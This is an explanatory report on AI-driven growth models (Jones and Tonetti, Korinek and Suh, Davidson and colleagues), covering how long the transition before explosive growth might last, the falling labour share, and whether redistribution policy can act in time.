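# Whether Inequality and the Falling Labour Share Can Be Addressed Before AI Makes Growth Explosive

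## The question, and the terms it uses

Economists who model the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree a good deal about how soon it will make economic growth explosive, meaning far faster than anything in history. In some of their models, machines take over one kind of work after another for decades before this happens, while in others the wait is much shorter. The years before growth becomes explosive are a transition period. Suppose AI automates more work every year for the next few decades, while the economy grows only a little faster than usual and most of the extra income goes to people who own machines, software and shares. Would that give governments enough time to change who gains?

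In February 2026, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti offered a hopeful answer in a talk on their model of automation. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*, explosive growth might come, but with a delay of about 75 years, so humanity might have time to solve its problems with inequality, political economy (roughly, who holds power over the economy) and the dangers of AI itself. The 75-year figure came from an early draft of the model. The model includes no government, taxes or elections, so the hope about inequality needs other kinds of evidence.

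### The terms

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and companies. If workers receive $60 billion of an economy's $100 billion income, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Workers' total pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If the same economy grows to $150 billion and the labour share drops to 50%, workers receive $75 billion, a quarter more than before.

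In what economists call a task-based model, output comes from many tasks that either workers or machines can do, and a firm automates one task at a time by switching it from workers to machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that firms switch when the two cost the same. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. The firm won't buy software that costs $4 an invoice, but it will at $2.90, saving ten cents on each. The large saving comes later, as software keeps getting cheaper while clerks' wages hold steady or rise.

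Automation can spread widely without raising the capital share much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. The task figures are rough, because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call heroic. Falling prices help explain why the capital share rose so little. Jones (2025) gave the example of computers in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Computers have spread everywhere in the last 25 years, but their share of US income fell from about 3% to 2% because their price dropped faster than their number grew.

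"Explosive growth" often means growth of 30% a year or more, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years and is almost 14 times as large after ten. By comparison, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. In a stricter, mathematical sense, growth is explosive if it feeds on itself so strongly that output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. No real economy could do that, so a model with this kind of growth must stop describing the economy by that date.

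The policy lag is the time from a problem's start to a policy's effect. Governments have to recognise the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Suppose statisticians need two years to be sure that the labour share is falling, a legislature needs three more to pass a tax, and the tax office needs another two to start collecting it. The lag is then seven years. If the labour share falls by one percentage point a year, seven points of national income will have moved from workers to owners before the government collects any of the tax.

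### Why a falling labour share tends to raise inequality

Most people get most of their income from work, and a small part of the population owns most of the capital. As an illustration with made-up round numbers, suppose the top tenth of the population gets 30% of all labour income and 75% of all capital income. If the labour share is 60%, the top tenth gets 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 75% = 48% of all income.

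| Labour share | Top tenth's labour income | Top tenth's capital income | Top tenth's share of all income | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 30% | 48% | 52% |
| 30% | 9% | 52.5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

(All columns are percentages of the economy's total income.)

Ownership and the spread of wages are the same in every row. Inequality rises only because income has moved from wages, which most people earn, to capital, which few people own much of. If the top tenth also got 30% of capital income, it would get 30% of all income whatever the labour share. This is the reasoning behind proposals to give everyone a stake in capital. The calculation also leaves out taxes, transfers and any effect of automation on the gap between high and low wages, which is why the claim is qualified with "tends to".

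Ownership may not stay the same. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Labour and capital used to need each other. A hammer is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, and this slowed the growth of fortunes. Machines that work without people would remove that constraint. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, answers that labour's share vanishes only under one of two extreme assumptions: that people have no comparative advantage left in any task, or that the return on capital stays high enough forever for savers to keep accumulating it. The bottom row of the table is therefore a limiting case, but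 inequality is already much higher in the middle row.

### Jones's case for optimism

Jones (2026) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that asks what happens if machines can perform every task a human can. He thinks it distinctly possible that growth would then rise above the 2% a year it has followed for 150 years, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. These are essential tasks that people still do, or that machines still do slowly, and they limit total output however good machines become at the rest. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. In slides from May 2026, Jones estimates that an infinite supply of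 software would make the United States about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy.

On his blog, Conversable Economist, the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, concluded from the essay that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. Jones expects the effects to be slow but still large, with AI changing the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In his February 2026 slides, he urged people to use the intervening years to prepare, naming political economy and inequality as issues to address.

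He says much less about who gets the income. His February slides describe labour as the main asset that many people trade in order to consume, and say this is likely to change. By May he had softened this to asking whether it could change. He adds that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous income to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. He then asks, "Transition hard?" In the San Francisco talk he had called sharing the abundance a matter of political economy, not economics. There ought to be a deal that leaves everyone better off, but reaching it is difficult.

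Showing that such a deal can exist is the easier part. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Anton Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) uses simple models to show that, under plausible conditions, taxes that do not distort the economy can compensate the losers, even where machines come to dominate human labour. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how large the compensation would have to be. Labour income is total income multiplied by the labour share, so workers can earn as much from a smaller share of a larger total. Tabarrok assumes that without AI, growth would be 2% and the labour share 60%. If AI raises growth to 5%, the labour share can fall to about 45% over ten years and workers as a group will still earn what they would have earned without AI. At 10% growth, it can fall to 28%. If it instead falls to 22.9%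 at that growth rate, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP closes the gap.

Benjamin Jones, another growth economist, reaches a similar view by a different argument. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, published in AI Frontiers, he argues that workers should hope for AI that is far better than the people it replaces, because mediocre AI would take the jobs without bringing abundance. He adds that the transition can still cause hardship for some workers. Tabarrok likewise cautions that whole occupations can lose heavily even while the aggregate holds up.

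### Money that arrives late

Tabarrok's calculations depend on growth and displacement arriving together. He accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share falls steeply while growth stays ordinary, and weak links could produce that combination for a while. In an illustrative case using his starting numbers, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% over ten years and growth remains at 2%. The economy is then 22% larger than today, but workers as a group earn 9% less than today and 25% less than they would have earned without AI. Making up that 25% would take 15% of GDP, about two and a half times what US federal payroll taxes raise. If growth then jumps to 10% while the labour share stays at 45%, total labour income catches up with its old path in less than four years. That recovery, by year fourteen, would be little comfort to someone who lost a career in year three.

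Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that labour income is the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies, and that this base may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. In this example, a flat 25% tax on wages raises 15% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, but only a little over 11% when it is 45%. Other taxes could replace the lost revenue, but the government would have to enact them, and the people who would pay them have been getting richer.

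Political power is the more worrying difficulty. Workers can press for a share of the gains because employers need them, and because they vote and their taxes pay for the state. If AI weakens some of that leverage before it makes the economy very rich, workers may no longer be able to insist on the transfer by the time it becomes affordable. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues, without measurements, that political systems often respond slowly to shifts in work, and that the damage to institutions may already be deep by the time displacement shows up in tax receipts or public anger. Jones raised a geographical version of the problem in slides for a 2025 talk at the International Monetary Fund, where he followed his remark about the enormous pie with a question about developing economies, whose governments cannot tax profits that companies book in California.

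Losses may not run ahead of gains, because weak links also protect workers. Scarce tasks earn high returns, and workers collect those returns as long as they do the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case, the capital share stays close to its present level even as growth speeds up. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Uber drivers may fare worse, because a self-driving car does their whole job. The aggregate labour share could therefore hold steady for years while particular groups lose a great deal, and economy-wide statistics would be slow to show those losses.

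### What the evidence has to settle

The original question comes apart into three:

1. How long does the transition last?
2. How early does the distributional harm come?
3. How fast can policy act?

Estimates of how long the transition will take differ widely. In the faster of two scenarios in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard Jones speak, objected in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that even this is too slow, and expected growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. The disagreement extends to policy. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, Cheng and Schaal (2026) describe one camp that regards AI as a normal technology and another that expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade.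 They attribute the stale debate over whether people need retraining or a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone) to this split.

Harm could come early even if explosive growth comes late. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* starts from a warning by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and that 10% to 20% of workers could be unemployed within five years. Whether or not that forecast is right, a remedy that takes seven years would come too late for people who lose their jobs in the first five, even if the whole transition takes forty. The policy lag should therefore be compared with the onset of harm, while the date of explosive growth matters mainly for when the money arrives. A long transition may even be worse for workers than a short one, if they lose out early and the abundance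 that was meant to compensate them is decades away.

Bottlenecks in the economy give governments more time by delaying explosive growth without any new policy, though they may do little to delay job losses in occupations that AI can already take over. Governments could also gain time by deliberately slowing AI. In the San Francisco talk, Jones suggested taxing the chips that train AI models at roughly ten times their price and spending the revenue on safety research. He was concerned with catastrophic risks rather than inequality, and he conceded that the tax would also delay benefits such as cures for cancer. It would also require China's agreement and outside inspectors. Such a slowdown could delay both job losses and growth, but it would itself take time to put in place, and a government that cannot pass a tax on capital in time may not be able to pass a tax on chips in time either.

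## Growth models: how long before growth becomes explosive

How long the bottlenecks delay explosive growth depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti stand out for fitting such a model to decades of American data, and the hope of a long transition rests largely on their work, which they are still revising. In their January 2026 draft, growth explodes even if automation continues as before. In the March draft, it no longer does in the main version of that case, so it matters which draft a figure comes from.

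### From tasks to output

Total output in the model is

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

Yᵢ is how much of task i people or machines do, αᵢ is how much the task matters, and Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better products. (Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks, which turns the sum into an integral.) Because σ is below 1, the exponent on each task is negative. If people and machines do very little of a task, its term is enormous and pulls output towards zero. A task in infinite supply has a term of zero, so it no longer limits output, but more of it adds nothing.

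Suppose there are two equally important tasks and σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used in March. Doubling one task raises output by 25%. Making it infinite raises output by only 35%, so the first doubling delivers most of the possible gain.

Their evidence for a σ of 0.3 is indirect. Most studies estimate how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite run from about 0.3 to 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because they also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. Computers' share of income has fallen as they have become abundant, which is also what we would expect if σ is below 1. All of this evidence comes from an economy in which each machine did a narrow range of things.

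Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely:

Yᵢ = ψₖKᵢ + ψₗLᵢ

Here ψₖ is how much of the task a unit of capital does, ψₗ is how much a worker does, r is the cost of a unit of capital, and w is the wage. A firm uses machines when a dollar of machinery does at least as much of the task as a dollar of labour, which is when ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w.

Firms switch from people to machines when the two cost the same, so switching by itself adds nothing to productivity. The whole gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. The model's list of tasks is fixed, so new kinds of work enter it only as better ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor.

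### Seventy years of automation, as counted by ChatGPT

Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in American private business rose by 1.2% a year. This is the part of output growth that extra workers and extra machines do not account for. Jones and Tonetti split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

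The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks plus everything in Z, is about zero. This is plausible because, without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950. Nearly all the growth comes from the second term. Strictly, −0.1% is an upper bound on the baseline and 3.6% is a lower bound on the second term. Both bounds rest on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

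They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. At least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened, because machines would still have done only the same third of the tasks, and the other two thirds would have limited growth.

The weak point is the count of tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed 100 or 150 tasks per industry that people could in principle do and that the industry needed throughout the period, then estimated what fraction of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. The averages give the rise from 33% to 81%, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The draft's prompt for the car industry still refers to "the fraction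 of farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version.

The results depend heavily on that 1.7%. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true rate is half as high, the baseline rises from −0.1% to 1.1%, and machines' measured advantage over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The historical case for automation as the main source of growth would then largely disappear, leaving little to project forward. ChatGPT could equally have counted too few tasks. In a disclaimer in their January draft, Jones and Tonetti call the estimates the key "weak link" in the results. In March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

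Jones and Tonetti's figure for past growth has also changed. In their January slides, which use σ = 0.5, the loss from freezing automation in 1950 is 134% of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. In the March draft, the loss is 57% at σ = 0.1. Automation accounts for at least half of past growth in all of these versions, if ChatGPT's count is roughly right.

### What infinite software would be worth

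Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks that now earns a share s of national income, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software earns about 2% of American income. Labour earns about two thirds, and if half of that pays for cognitive work, then s is one third for all cognitive labour. The gains are very sensitive to σ:

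| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive labour (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

(The draft prints 18% for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.)

The 2% that Jones quotes for software in his talks is the result at σ = 0.5, but his journal article appears to use a lower value. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports his calculation in the article that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19% even if it made up half of all inputs. With s at one half, the formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2 and 35% when σ is 0.3.

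These are one-off gains. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years and σ = 0.3, growth would be about 1.7 percentage points higher for that decade and then fall back. That would be a remarkable increase, but growth would still be far below 30% a year. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, so Jones and Tonetti go on to build a larger model.

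Under the same formula, a task in infinite supply earns nothing, which can leave workers as a group worse off. If national income starts at 100, with cognitive workers, manual workers and owners of capital each receiving about 33, infinite cognitive machines raise the total to 119 at σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers find no other work, they earn nothing, and manual workers and owners of capital each get just under 60. Workers' combined income then falls from 67 to just under 60, although the economy is a fifth richer. At σ = 0.5, the total is 150 and manual workers get 75, so workers' combined income rises, but the former cognitive workers still earn nothing.

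In practice, displaced workers would move into manual jobs, raising output and pushing down manual wages, so the example is extreme. In it, strong bottlenecks protect the people who work at the bottleneck, but they also keep the economy too small to compensate everyone else easily. Jones draws a similar contrast for catastrophic risks in his May slides, where weak links delay the large benefits but harms can come quickly.

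### Two simulations of the future

In the larger model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds research that produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Weak links slow this flywheel because the tasks that people still do limit the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, which they call a continuation of historical patterns, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady 2% growth. Other economists' estimates for the next few years are also small. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe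 Aghion and Simon Bunel, who revised some of his choices and got 0.7 points.

In the second simulation, which breaks with past trends, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times what they would have been on the old trend. This is the simulation in which income can become infinite shortly before 2060.

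Jones's May slides update both cases. The slow case hardly changes, with growth gradually rising to 3.0% late in the century instead of 2.9%. The fast case speeds up considerably, with growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2050, incomes in the fast case are more than 23 times the old trend, up from about 7 times in the March draft, after about a month of revision.

The calendar dates in any version need some care, because growth of 4.2% in 2020 would have been more than double the American trend, and the economy was plainly not on that path. The 40 years in the March simulation are better counted from when machines across the whole economy begin to improve like computers. If that began today, the explosion would come in the 2060s.

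### Φ, or whether growth feeds on itself

Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It describes how strongly the flywheel feeds back on itself. For the case where people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there, they derive

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × s/(1−s))

The first factor describes research. λ measures how much extra effort adds, and φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas become much harder to find as they accumulate. In the second factor, θₗ and θₖ measure how strongly new ideas improve people and machines, respectively, at their tasks. The long-run capital share, s, measures how much of the economy benefits from the better machines.

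When Φ is above 1, each round of the feedback loop raises growth by more than the last, and growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. The historical numbers give Φ = 0.95, so with population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth is 0.95 × 1% / 0.05, or 19%. At that rate the economy would double roughly every four years, although this isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense. Growth would take so long to reach 19% that nobody alive today would see it.

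When Φ is this close to 1, long-run growth is very sensitive to its exact value. At Φ = 0.90, growth would be 9%, and at 0.98 it would be 49%. The January slides had Φ at 1.40, well above the threshold for explosive growth. The March draft also contains a slip that affects Φ. Its formula for the long-run capital share is 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ describes how quickly machines' advantage fades on harder tasks. The printed values, μ = 3.46 and σ = 0.3, give 0.41, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.36, which is what σ = 0.2 would give. With 0.41, Φ is about 1.13, and growth becomes explosive in the slow case as well.

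It would still explode very slowly. For a rough idea of the timing, Jones and Tonetti replace the whole economy with a single quantity whose growth rate rises with its level. If it starts out growing at rate g, it becomes infinite after

t = 1/((Φ−1)g) years.

For the computer numbers, Φ is 2.06 and g is 4.2%, so t is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22.5 years, rounded up to 23. The full simulation gives about 40 years because it also tracks the build-up of capital and the wearing away of the weak links. For the January slides, the same shortcut gives 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or 178 years, and a Φ of 1.13 with growth starting at 2% gives well over 300. Whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1 therefore determines what happens in the very long run but makes little difference this century. The starting growth rate matters just as much for the date, and a slow start delays it a great deal.

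The shortcut also shows that abundance comes late. With Φ at 2.06, growth passes 30% only about three years before the end. A government counting on explosive growth to pay for redistribution would have good but not explosive growth for most of the transition, and then very little time to adapt.

### Three endings that look the same for decades

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three ways, and the endings could hardly differ more for workers.

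| Which tasks machines take over | Capital share in the end | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, by some finite date | 100% | Explosive |
| All but a share that approaches zero and never reaches it | Steady at about 36% | 19% with the historical numbers, explosive with the computer numbers |
| All but 3%, which people do forever | 0% | About 0.5%, the rate at which people improve |

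In the bottom row, machines eventually become so plentiful that they are worth almost nothing, and the people doing the last few tasks receive all the income. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Output still rises a lot before then. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3, but further growth would depend on people getting better at the other 5%.

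With the historical numbers, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years because they differ only in the last few per cent of tasks. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and at the historical rate of 1.7% a year it would take over a century for that to shrink to 3%. Automation speeds up in the simulations, so the economy reaches those last tasks sooner, but until it gets near them no one could tell from growth statistics which path it is on. The capital share should give little warning either, because in this model it depends on how far automation has gone, and the three cases are almost identical up to that point.

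A finance ministry hoping to use the transition to prepare could track growth and the capital share for fifty years and still not know whether workers would end up with all of the income or none of it. To find out, it would have to check whether machines are making progress on the tasks that seem to need people. Otherwise it would need a policy that works in either case, such as one that pays out more as the labour share falls.

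The simulations can't show when individual workers get hurt, because the model has only one kind of worker and one wage, and workers move to another task as soon as a machine takes over theirs.

### Starting the loop inside AI research

Other modellers begin with a much smaller loop. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) examines a claim that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automating AI research is enough for a growth explosion, even though robotics may take longer and regulation may slow the use of AI in medicine and law, because millions of automated researchers will solve the remaining bottlenecks.

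Davidson and colleagues' theory of ideas is close to that of Jones and Tonetti. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that they and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, both use the semi-endogenous approach. In this approach ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population, but the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as chips and software improve.

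A made-up example shows why the smaller loop can run so much faster. Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI software, the software's efficiency starts out doubling every year, and each doubling makes the next come about 13% sooner (Φ = 1.2). Jones and Tonetti's shortcut then gives a time to explosion of 1/(0.2 × 0.69), or about seven years. An economy growing at 2% with the same Φ would take 250 years. Most of the gap comes from the starting speed, and very little from disagreement about increasing returns. If Φ for AI research were 0.9, progress would slow down and there would be no explosion.

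Explosive progress in software would not be enough to make economic growth explosive. By the formula above, infinitely good cognitive machines would add 19% to output at σ = 0.3. For output to grow 30% every year, the automated researchers would have to solve everything else too, including the robots, the factories that make them and the power stations that run them. The growth economist Benjamin Jones, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, argues that bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. The two groups disagree mainly about these bottlenecks. They can agree about how capable AI will become and still make forecasts decades apart, because one expects AI to remove the physical bottlenecks quickly and the other expects them to ease at about the usual pace.

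Epoch AI's interactive model GATE, released in 2025, simulates the wider feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users choose the assumptions, such as how much computing power full automation would take, so the model produces a range of possible transitions rather than a single date.

The arguments behind GATE predate it. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, reviewed the case that AI could speed up growth about tenfold. Their main argument concerned returns to scale. An investor can double the number of machines but not the number of workers, so growth that comes from adding machines eventually runs into a shortage of people. If AI can do what people do, investment can double both, and any new ideas raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive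 growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. They left open how severely governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would matter. AI has changed a great deal since then, but researchers still disagree largely about those two things. Jones and Tonetti include Erdil and Besiroglu's review, GATE, the paper by Davidson and colleagues, and Korinek and Suh's wage scenarios among works that show explosive growth is theoretically possible.

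### The case against the weak-links numbers

Two critics have examined Jones and Tonetti's assumptions in some detail. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical half of the paper and expects it to become a standard reference. But he objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He argues that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago, so the model is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who believes that the last few years of AI progress are something new.

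Coey suggests several changes to the model. It assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but firms have good reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. They also had that reason throughout the twentieth century, so the historical automation rate already includes the results. The objection therefore matters only if AI makes targeted research more successful than it used to be. Coey thinks it might. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and direct their efforts better, which would raise λ.

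If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, then by the formula for Φ, the historical case would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, and steady growth would become explosive. The shortcut still puts that explosion roughly 120 years away. The effect is much larger in practice with the computer numbers, where Φ would rise from 2.06 to about 3.1 and the estimated time to the explosion would fall from 23 years to 11.

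Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third input, which companies could accumulate by investing in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a digital worker is a machine that can do nearly every computer task when it arrives, whereas earlier machines took over tasks one at a time. If digital workers can also learn the remaining tasks, slow-growing human labour is no longer the main limit on growth. Coey adds that people often work with AI on a task instead of handing it over, so better machines might raise human productivity at the bottlenecks. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them, and he gives no date for explosive growth.

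Bayesian Investor, the blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, separates how fast machines take over tasks from how much the remaining tasks limit output, two numbers that Jones and Tonetti combine. He argues that the second causes most of the delay and stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. He expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which he considers too early to show that AI has become a general-purpose learner. He thinks the model would produce his forecast with his assumptions, though his post doesn't include such a run.

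In the weak-links calculation, automating all cognitive work raises output by only a fifth, so the length of the transition depends on how soon machines can do physical work too. That makes progress in robotics a better guide than any growth statistic. Bayesian Investor expects some limits on growth to remain after 2030, chiefly things like energy, but he doesn't draw out what this means for inequality. The high return on a scarce resource goes to workers if the resource is their labour, such as kindergarten teaching, but to the owners of power stations if it is electricity. The labour share could therefore fall even while growth stayed well short of explosive.

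Jones and Tonetti's March draft came out eighteen days after Coey's post. Intentionally or not, it addresses part of the objection by adding a simulation that breaks with the past to what had been a single historical calibration. They describe the two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. Both critics would say the fast simulation isn't extreme enough. It applies the pace of the fastest-improving industry in the historical data to everything, so it still excludes a machine that can learn any job.

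The estimates in the table don't all count from the same year, and several of the models give conditions for explosive growth but no date.

| Model or forecast | Key assumption | Implied length of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | σ = 0.5, automation continues as before | Explosion after about 178 years by the shortcut; output 19% above trend by 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026, historical patterns | σ = 0.3, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | More than 75 years; growth about 2.5% in 2075 |
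| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026, break with the past | σ = 0.3, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | About 40 years from the start of the faster improvement |
| Jones and Tonetti, either simulation, with permanent weak links | People always do 3% of tasks | Growth never becomes infinite and eventually falls to 0.5% |
| Bayesian Investor | General-purpose robots arrive around 2030 | Under 14 years; growth of at least 30% by 2040 |
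| Davidson and colleagues | AI automates AI research | No date; the question is whether this loop is enough |
| GATE | Investment in computing power drives automation | Varies with the user's settings |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace human labour broadly | No date; roughly tenfold faster growth is plausible after that |

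## Distribution models: wages, the labour share and wealth along the way

Jones and Tonetti's simulations do not settle when workers begin to lose. Other economists have modelled wages, the labour share or private wealth through the transition, and they disagree about the order of events. In some models, wages collapse in the same few years that growth takes off. In others, wages fall first and take decades to recover. There are also serious arguments that workers gain on average throughout.

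### Two forces on the wage

When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it compete for work in the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But automation also makes the task's output cheaper and more plentiful, so people have more to spend, and the tasks that still require people become relatively scarce. This pushes wages up and is called the productivity effect.

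In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out which effect is stronger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit on what machines can handle rises exponentially, in line with computing power. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is below 1, but here a unit of capital does the same amount of an automated task as a worker.

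Labour is scarce in this model as long as each automated task has more units of capital than each human task has workers. If the economy has ten units of capital for every worker, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that, too few human tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people work at tasks that machines can already do, and every worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

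Wages fall steeply before that point. With ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, they rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. Between there and 91%, wages fall by about 85% while output grows by about a third. A low σ, which protects workers in the weak-links argument, makes wages rise higher and then fall more steeply, but it doesn't change the 91% threshold.

This calculation holds the amount of capital fixed. In a real economy, high returns lead owners to build more machines, which makes labour scarce again and pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh therefore treat wages as depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

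### How long wages keep rising

Four simulations of the race all start from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and the labour share is 66%.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, forever | Rise along with output | About 2% |
| Baseline AGI | Reach zero in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Climbs to 18% |
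| Aggressive AGI | Reach zero in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Climbs to 18%, sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Depends on investment, then on slower automation |

The 20-year and 5-year timelines are assumptions, taken from the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. The order of events comes from the model. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse at roughly the same time as growth takes off.

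The baseline scenario shows how wages can look healthy for years before they collapse. People start with 39% of the tasks and lose about two percentage points a year, which is 5% of their remaining tasks in the first year but 20% once they have only ten points left. By Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas, wages keep growing if human tasks shrink by less than 18% a year and collapse if they shrink faster. The baseline passes that rate in about year 14, roughly when its labour share begins to fall rapidly. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages end up at a little over a third of their original level.

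The 18% is the rate at which an economy run entirely by machines would grow with their chosen numbers, and it is generous. If such an economy grew by 5%, wages would collapse once human tasks shrank by more than 5% a year. That threshold is still about three times the historical pace of 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimate, so the model would predict the rise in wages since 1950, and that rise is little evidence of what would happen at a faster pace.

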